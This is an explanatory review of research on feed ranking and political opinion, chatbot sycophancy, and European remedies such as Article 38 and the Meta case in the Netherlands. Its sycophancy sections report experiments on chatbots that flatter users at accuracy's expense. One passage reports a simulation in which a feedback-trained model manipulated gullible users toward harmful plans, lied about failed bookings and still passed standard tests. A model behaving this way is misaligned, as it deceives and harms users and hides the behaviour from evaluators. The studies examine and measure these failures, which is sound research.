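About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so there were two experiments. One tested turning the algorithm off for some of the 3,759 people who started with it on, and the other tested turning it on for some of the 1,206 who started with it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

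| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

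A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. In concrete terms, turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable from about 20 to 25 per cent.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these shifts. This difference looks real, although a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another can easily arise by chance. If turning the algorithm off simply undid the effect of turning it on, the combined measure should have fallen by 0.12. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a fall of even a third of that size.

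The last row of the table combines party loyalty with feelings about the two parties. It doesn't cover belief polarisation, which may have risen. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the shift to the right appeared among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That would widen the policy gap between the two groups, but the sample was too small to test reliably whether the effect differed by party.

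Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feeds and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic ones, while the liberal share was nearly the same in both, at 32 and 33 per cent. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic ones, where posts from political activists and entertainment accounts replaced many of them. Seeing less than half as many news posts could easily affect what people learn, but the survey didn't test factual knowledge.

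These feeds don't fit Pariser's account of the filter bubble very well. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 5.4 per cent in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, it was 52.4 and 54.2 per cent. The algorithm raised the conservative share for both groups, but more for Democrats, so the large gap between the groups narrowed slightly, from 47 percentage points to 45. Posts by activists were an exception, since the algorithm favoured those from each group's own side.

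### Why turning it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. They recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, about 10 per cent followed a conservative account whether or not they had turned the algorithm off.

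If the algorithm shows Ben a post by an activist he has never heard of and he follows her, her posts will still appear after he switches to the chronological feed. This effect appears in the extension data, though the sample is small. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried the algorithm than for people who hadn't.

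This explanation also fits an earlier experiment, in which deactivating people's Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced their political polarisation. Unlike turning off the ranking, leaving the platform stops people from seeing posts by the accounts they follow.

But the people in the two starting groups may have differed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so those on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. A better test would turn the algorithm on for a random group of users and then off again for half of them.

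### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American presidential election. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

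People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports no significant difference in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, or knowledge of the election and the news.

A second experiment targeted echo chambers more directly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed.

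| | Usual Facebook feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Like-minded posts for each post from the other side | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The last row shows why the chronological experiment was a weak test of the filter-bubble theory. The chronological feed reduced both sides' shares in almost the same proportion, so the balance between them barely changed. The feed also showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

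The second experiment halved the ratio but had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. They also tested for effects within groups of users, divided by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and previous exposure to political or like-minded content. None of the 272 planned comparisons on the main outcomes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

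One likely reason is that Facebook users see little political content. Participants whose feeds ranked like-minded posts lower saw about 51 fewer of them a day. Only about 7 per cent of the posts a typical American user saw were political, so by a rough calculation each participant missed three or four like-minded political posts a day. On X, Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of all posts as political. Differences between the platforms, as well as the direction of the switch, may therefore help explain the different results.

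A third experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, which also had no significant effect on polarisation. Iyer notes that participants without reshared posts knew less about recent news, though the difference was not significant after weighting the sample to represent Facebook's users. Removing reshared posts can therefore remove news as well as partisan material.

Critics have questioned whether Facebook's algorithmic feed was typical during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiments, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological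 one. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent around the same time.

If the emergency changes caused that whole fall, the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about 29 per cent higher than the usual algorithm's, instead of 69 per cent higher. This correction is rough, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment. People on the algorithmic feed were using an unusually cautious version of it, so the criticism also affects the findings on attitudes, though less directly.

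Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. However, the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

The X experiment is consistent with Meta's null results, since turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes on either platform. But it makes those results less reassuring, because none of the Meta experiments turned ranking on for people who had been using a feed without it. Some of Facebook's influence could have come years earlier, when users first chose whom to follow. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect such effects. They found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently, which is some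 evidence against earlier influence, but even those users had already chosen friends and pages.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Another way to avoid depending on a company is to build a copy of its platform. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to look like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations.

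In the first three experiments, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for some participants, and three did for others. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a random side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

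Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each experiment was large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted recommendations had only two statistically significant effects, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones. Among moderates who started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05.

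The slant had a modest effect on what people watched, raising the share of like-minded videos they chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person chose four videos, so this amounts to a quarter to a half of one video per person. A difference that small was unlikely to change many minds.

The fourth experiment was a stronger test of "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Making the videos more extreme had no detectable effect on attitudes. Moderates moved modestly towards whichever side's videos they saw, so the videos could persuade people.

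The slant had larger effects on engagement, but it didn't always increase it. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier with slanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned liberal and didn't enjoy getting more conservative videos. If so, slanted recommendations keep people watching only when the slant suits them, which gives a platform a reason to tailor it to each viewer.

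Exploratory tests found no differences by age, political interest, YouTube use or college education. Liu and colleagues caution that a small, highly susceptible group could have gone undetected. The recommendations depended only on the video a person had just watched, whereas the real YouTube can use years of viewing history.

In the last experiment, almost 90 per cent of participants said they had learned something new, and the proportion didn't depend detectably on whether the videos became more extreme. But people can feel they have learned something from a one-sided video without their beliefs becoming more accurate.

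### The limits of turning ranking on and off

A chronological feed shows each user posts from the people they follow. It isn't uniform communication, because two users' feeds may have nothing in common. Turning off the algorithm removes the ranking by predicted interest but keeps the users' own selection. None of these experiments included the fair comparison, a single feed shown to everyone and designed to hold their attention.

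A chronological feed can also take different forms. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that its effects depend on which posts are eligible to appear. A feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently from one that also includes everything they share and posts from every group they have joined.

Researchers running an on-off experiment can also mistake a slant common to everyone's feeds for an effect of personalisation. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both Democrats and Republicans, which a single feed for everyone could also have done. In a different study of X around the 2024 election, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* that about 64 per cent of the partisan content in both Democrats' and Republicans' feeds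 came from the Republican side. The two studies classified content differently, so their figures don't show a trend.

Measures of polarisation can miss such a slant. If a feed pushes everyone equally to the right, liberals become less extreme and conservatives more so, and average extremity may not change. Nyhan and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing whether effects differed between liberals and conservatives.

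Some effects of ranking reach everyone on a platform, whichever feed they use. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts will also appear in chronological feeds. Suppose this raises hostility by five points among all users, and seeing the algorithmic feed raises it by one more. An experiment that compares the two feeds will find an effect of one point, although the algorithm has raised hostility by six points among people who use the algorithmic feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of social media rest on assumptions that such interactions between users can easily violate, and recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

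The experiments are also short. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. Affective polarisation, however, can change quickly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed it within ten days by moving hostile political posts up or down users' feeds on X. The length of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment alone is therefore unlikely to explain why it found no such effect.

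The largest gap is in the evidence on learning. These experiments mostly measured attitudes, which have no correct answer. The Meta experiments did include questions about news and false claims, and Jaidka and colleagues asked people whether particular events had happened, such as Mexico electing its first female president. But these questions were asked only before and after the experiment, so they could have missed differences in how quickly people learned. If one feed had shown users news of the Mexican election on the day and another three weeks later, both groups could have given the same answers in the final survey.

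## Chatbots that adapt to what each user believes

A feed has to infer Ana's beliefs from her clicks. If she asks a chatbot, "The lower speed limit has cut accidents, hasn't it?", her question shows what she believes. The chatbot can immediately tailor its reply to that belief, the reply can change her belief, and her next message will reflect the change. Tailoring and belief can reinforce each other in this way many times in one conversation.

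Most research on this concerns *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user at the cost of accuracy. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy. If the limit did cut accidents, a chatbot that agrees with both Ana and Ben gives Ana a correct answer, and only Ben gets a worse answer than an honest chatbot would give.

### A loop that can mislead a careful reasoner

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) mention almost 300 documented cases of people becoming confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. They built a model to test whether sycophancy could cause this even in someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

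Suppose that person is Carla and the speed limit worked, though she initially gives that a probability of one half. She begins each round by stating an opinion, and the surer she is that the limit worked, the more likely she is to say so. The chatbot then draws two relevant facts, each with a 0.6 probability of pointing to the truth, and makes a claim about one of them. Carla multiplies her odds that the limit worked by 3/2 if the claim favours the limit and by 2/3 if it doesn't, and she carries her new belief into the next round.

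An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot picks the claim that most supports the opinion Carla has just stated, but is not designed to lead her to either answer. It can always support her if it can invent claims, but if it can report only true facts, it can support her only when at least one of the two fits her opinion. When she says that the limit failed, this happens 64 per cent of the time ($1-0.6^2=0.64$).

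The table shows what follows from these numbers if every reply is sycophantic and the conversation has no time limit.

| Chatbot | Misleading replies when Carla says "it worked" | Misleading replies when she says "it failed" | Chance that she ever becomes 99% sure it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 16% | 64% | 15% |
| Sycophantic, can invent claims | 0% | 100% | 50% |

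Users who start out wrong are the most likely to be misled. If Ana and Ben talk to the sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts, the same calculation gives Ana a 0.6 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure that the limit failed, and Ben a 63 per cent chance. Once a user's belief in the truth falls below 0.29, most of this chatbot's replies lower it further.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated chatbots that were sycophantic only some of the time, running 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy. Even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, significantly more simulated users became 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer than with an impartial chatbot. This was true whether or not the chatbot could invent claims.

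One simulation separated the effect of tailoring from that of falsehood by including a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. This chatbot misled fewer users than the sycophantic one at every rate of invention. When every reply was invented, it misled about 23 per cent of users within 100 rounds, compared with about 50 per cent for the sycophantic chatbot, so tailoring roughly doubled the share of users misled.

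So far, Carla has reasoned perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, which is a form of selection neglect. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and only has to work out how often this one is sycophantic. Warning users in this way helped a great deal but did not fully protect them. A chatbot that could invent claims still misled more of them than an impartial one did, as long as no more than half its replies were sycophantic. Beyond that, users recognised the sycophancy from its constant agreement and discounted what it told them. A chatbot that selected true facts was harder to detect, and it misled warned users more often than the one that invented claims.

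The remaining risk is small, however, because the ceiling on how often readers who update correctly can be misled still applies to Carla after she is warned. If the speed limit worked, the chance that she becomes 99 per cent sure it failed is at most about 1 per cent, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very low rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real users also probably face a higher risk, since no warning label could tell them so exactly how a chatbot picks its replies.

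### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also mislead people by giving them examples that fit their current theory. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that such examples bring a group of users no closer to the truth on average. Suppose Ana's belief in state 1 is $\mu$, she states each answer as often as she believes it, and the chatbot draws an example $d$ as if her stated answer were true. Her average belief afterwards is

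$$\sum_d \left[\mu P(d\mid 1)+(1-\mu)P(d\mid 0)\right]\times\frac{\mu P(d\mid 1)}{\mu P(d\mid 1)+(1-\mu)P(d\mid 0)}=\mu$$

The bracket is the chance that she sees $d$, and the fraction is her belief after seeing it. The bracket cancels, leaving her original belief. The true state does not appear in the formula.

Individual users still become more certain. If the process continues long enough, 80 per cent of users like Ana become sure that the limit worked and 20 per cent become sure that it failed, whether or not it actually worked. For users like Ben, the figures are reversed. The gap between the two groups' average beliefs stays at 0.60, but people who began with the same belief have moved to opposite extremes.

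The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model polarises people more than this, because it always picks the most agreeable claim instead of a typical example. If it can invent claims, one reply raises the average belief of users like Ana from 0.80 to 0.83 and lowers that of users like Ben from 0.20 to 0.17.

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with 557 people and a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Every sequence the researchers specified obeyed the true rule, so the difference was in which valid examples people saw.

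| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A participant who guessed that the rule was "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12 from the chatbot instructed to give sequences that fitted the guess, or 2-8-14 from the one instructed to contradict it. The ordinary chatbot, which had no such instructions, had much the same effect as the one instructed to fit the guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

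The evidence that contradicting people helps is weaker. The difference between the chatbot that fitted the guess (8.4 per cent) and the one that contradicted it (14.1 per cent) could easily be chance, and contradicting the guess worked less well than ignoring it. This may be because 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still suggests equal steps, so it can lead people from one overly narrow rule to another.

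A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not how to choose sequences. Of the participants who used it, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the share for the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the tone in this task.

### Experiments on opinions and decisions

People have more reason to defend their political views than their guesses about a number puzzle. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more, chose them more often and considered them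 unbiased.

The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made users' attitudes more extreme and certain, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore keep a chatbot's friendly manner and still have it present both sides.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together even though it was sycophantic. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support an inflationary policy. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot before deciding. Conversations lasted up to four minutes.

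| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned opposite ways, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. It probably narrowed because 38 per cent of the chatbot's arguments still opposed the user's leaning, and some of these were new to the user. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

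Comparing the two chatbots better isolates the effect of tailoring, because both gave people information. The extra sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, which cancelled most of the benefit of talking to a chatbot at all. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain of their answers, but apparently reduced their errors by less than the other chatbot did.

These results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, who, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, saw no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models made deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable. Whether a chatbot divides people may therefore depend on how many opposing arguments remain in its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy could do more harm on questions closer to people's identity than most of the tasks in their study.

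The researchers tested whether the ordinary chatbot was unusually balanced by sending the same opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the experiment. Heavy users didn't seem more vulnerable to polarisation, as the chatbot narrowed differences in opinion more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users.

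A few minutes of conversation can't show whether the effects build up. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but were no more certain of their views than those with a neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

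This is some evidence against a feedback loop of growing certainty in ordinary use. But the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any such loop had to start again in each one.

### Memory and user profiles

Many chatbots now store details about their users and use them in later conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then gave several models either these conversations or a memory profile based on them, and asked for new replies to requests for personal advice.

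Memory profiles increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Tailoring doesn't explain all of the increase, because artificial conversations unrelated to the user also made Gemini and Llama more agreeable.

Jain and colleagues had the students rate how closely each explanation of a political topic matched their own views. The explanations mirrored a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 per cent. A more accurate profile of a user can therefore make a chatbot's replies more one-sided.

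In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, which makes the Llama models, tried to distinguish sycophancy from a model agreeing more often because the user is right more often. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, labelled whether each claim deserved agreement, and counted only *inappropriate agreement*, in which a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

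Adding an earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised agreement, while long analytical texts slightly lowered it. Personal material in general seems to encourage agreement, even when it doesn't match the user. Each model gave only one reply to a fixed message, so the experiment measures a profile's effect on that reply, not on the course of a whole conversation.

### Training that rewards approval

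One common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public datasets of people's choices between replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

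When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, members of the public voting in Chatbot Arena preferred agreeable replies by a margin of 23 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred less agreeable replies. The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement. A model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to correct some users and flatter others.

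Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced an extreme version of this in simulation. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice. A few rewarded encouragement to give in, and the background descriptions of these few hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

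Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This is personalisation in the strict sense, because the model could earn the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, because those tests contained few of the cues that triggered harmful replies.

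The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In a separate setting, where the model had been lying about failed travel bookings, they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

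No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how common such ratings are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later results support its assumption that the reward for agreement differs between users, but the average preference they found is far weaker than the one Williams and colleagues gave their susceptible users. They also found that the instructions given to AI graders during training may be another source of sycophancy. A small Llama model trained with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when the instructions played those values down.

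### Approval and time spent

When a user holds a mistaken belief, a chatbot trained for approval tends to reinforce it quickly, while one whose owner is paid for users' time tends to correct it slowly. Suppose Ben wrongly tells a chatbot that the speed limit failed. If its training rewarded approval, the chatbot may agree immediately, which leaves him surer and perhaps ready to end the conversation. An owner paid by the minute would rather make him less sure, because in the models of attention discussed earlier, users stay longer when they are uncertain.

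The two goals may still coincide if people return to a chatbot that agrees with them. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less willing to use it again. People may like some agreement, but no more than ordinary chatbots already give them. If so, a company seeking repeat visits would have little reason to add more.

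## Remedies: removing the profile, taxing engagement, changing the ranking

The owner of Ana and Ben's app delays and tailors his news because he knows what each of them believes and is paid for their time. A regulator could limit what he knows about them, tax his earnings, or leave both alone and change which posts a feed puts first.

### Removing the profile

The European Union has tried to limit platforms' use of personal data. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X, Google and TikTok among those covered, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Under Article 38, as quoted in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, these companies must offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least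 one option "which is not based on profiling". EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that has complained about YouTube under this article, takes this to mean a feed whose content and order don't depend on automated analysis of the user's personal data, such as online behaviour.

An owner without profiles can't tell Ana from Ben, but he still wants their time. In the earlier example he would switch to the common stream, which would give Ben an answer sooner but a less accurate one on average. Article 38 doesn't say how a company should rank the alternative feed. A list of the most-clicked posts in the country would seem to comply, because it needs no profile of the reader. It could still inform the reader badly, for the same reasons as other popularity rankings.

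The article also requires only an option, so the profiled feed can remain the default. In the example, tailored streams keep one Ana and one Ben reading for a combined 7.6 weeks, compared with 5.0 for the common stream. An owner who has to offer both therefore has a reason to make switching to the common stream awkward. A small inconvenience is enough to deter a reader, because she values both streams exactly as much as leaving.

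According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, the chronological option on Meta's Facebook and Instagram was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. In April 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and several others complained to the Irish regulator. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, hoping for a ruling before the Dutch election of 29 October.

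On 2 October 2025, the court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option easy to reach from the home page and the Reels video section, and to keep a user's choice when she moves around the app or reopens it. In the court's view, making users choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). But on 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year. Meta had said that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

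In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days. Meta no longer disputed in this appeal that it had broken the law, but said it would dispute this in separate proceedings. Bits of Freedom had also complained that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost useful functions. The court didn't rule on this complaint because the group had never attached a claim to it, so a company may still be able to make the unprofiled feed less useful.

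After months of testing, Bits of Freedom reported in August, in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), that Meta seemed to be following all the orders. The orders cover only Dutch users, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that the Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, hasn't yet explained what an accessible option should look like. Peers adds that the EU's courts haven't settled whether private groups can enforce the Act. Amazon asked the General Court to annul at least the part of its designation that required an unprofiled option, according to the judgment on CURIA (2025), the EU courts' website. It lost and has appealed.

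It is unclear how many people will use the option. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out how often users switch. X already offered both feeds, and about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the chronological one.

There is also little reason to expect that people who switch will soon think differently. In the field experiments, turning ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but turning on X's algorithm did. An app that returns to the profiled feed whenever it opens in effect keeps turning the algorithm back on. If the result from X carries over to Meta's apps, the order to remember a user's choice may matter more than the order to make the button easier to find.

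The European Commission's more recent cases target platforms' pursuit of engagement. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) named highly personalised recommendations among the features at fault, along with infinite scroll and autoplay. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", and calls the legal basis for this contestable. In November, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced a similar finding about "rabbit holes" of videos on sadness or body image. Both findings are preliminary and concern users' health, so neither tests whether people would end up with more accurate beliefs.

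### Taxing advertising

A tax is another way to target a platform's motive for maximising engagement. Saeedi and colleagues mention two examples: a tax that Maryland introduced in 2021 on the digital advertising revenue of large companies, and a flat 50 per cent tax that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed in 2024. Supporters of such taxes hope, among other things, to reduce misinformation.

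A flat tax may do nothing to the news that Ana and Ben receive. Suppose the owner earns $r$ for each week of reading and the government takes a share $t$ of it. If $\tau$ is the date at which the reader leaves and $\delta_P$ is the owner's discount rate, he now chooses his stream to maximise

$$(1-t)\,r\,E\left[\frac{1-e^{-\delta_P\tau}}{\delta_P}\right]$$

The tax multiplies everything the owner could earn by the same number and doesn't affect the reader's decision to stay or leave. The same streams will therefore keep her, and the one that earned him the most before the tax still does. For example, an owner who doesn't discount the future gets 2.77 from Carla if he promises the truth on a fixed date and 4.00 if he releases it at random. A 50 per cent tax cuts these to 1.39 and 2.00, so he still releases it at random, and Carla waits as long as she would without the tax.

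Saeedi and colleagues say only that a flat tax doesn't *necessarily* change the strategy. It can change it, for example, when tailoring costs money. Suppose a week of reading earns 1, and the data and engineers needed for tailoring cost 1.5 for each pair of readers. Without a tax, tailoring leaves the owner 7.6 − 1.5 = 6.1 from one Ana and one Ben, compared with 5.0 from the common stream. A 50 per cent tax on revenue reduces these to 2.3 and 2.5, because it halves the revenue but not the cost. The owner then gives up tailoring, as he would under a strict version of Article 38. A tax on profit, with the cost deducted first, wouldn't have this effect.

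The owner could also switch from adverts to selling access. In Hébert and Zhong's example, an owner paid for attention keeps the user for 0.42 units of time, while one who sells access can charge her up to 0.24. If advertisers pay 1 per unit of time, advertising earns more until the tax on it passes about 43 per cent. Under a 50 per cent tax, the owner would sell access and give the user the signals she prefers. Those signals are quicker but less accurate, so anyone who depends on her being right might be worse off.

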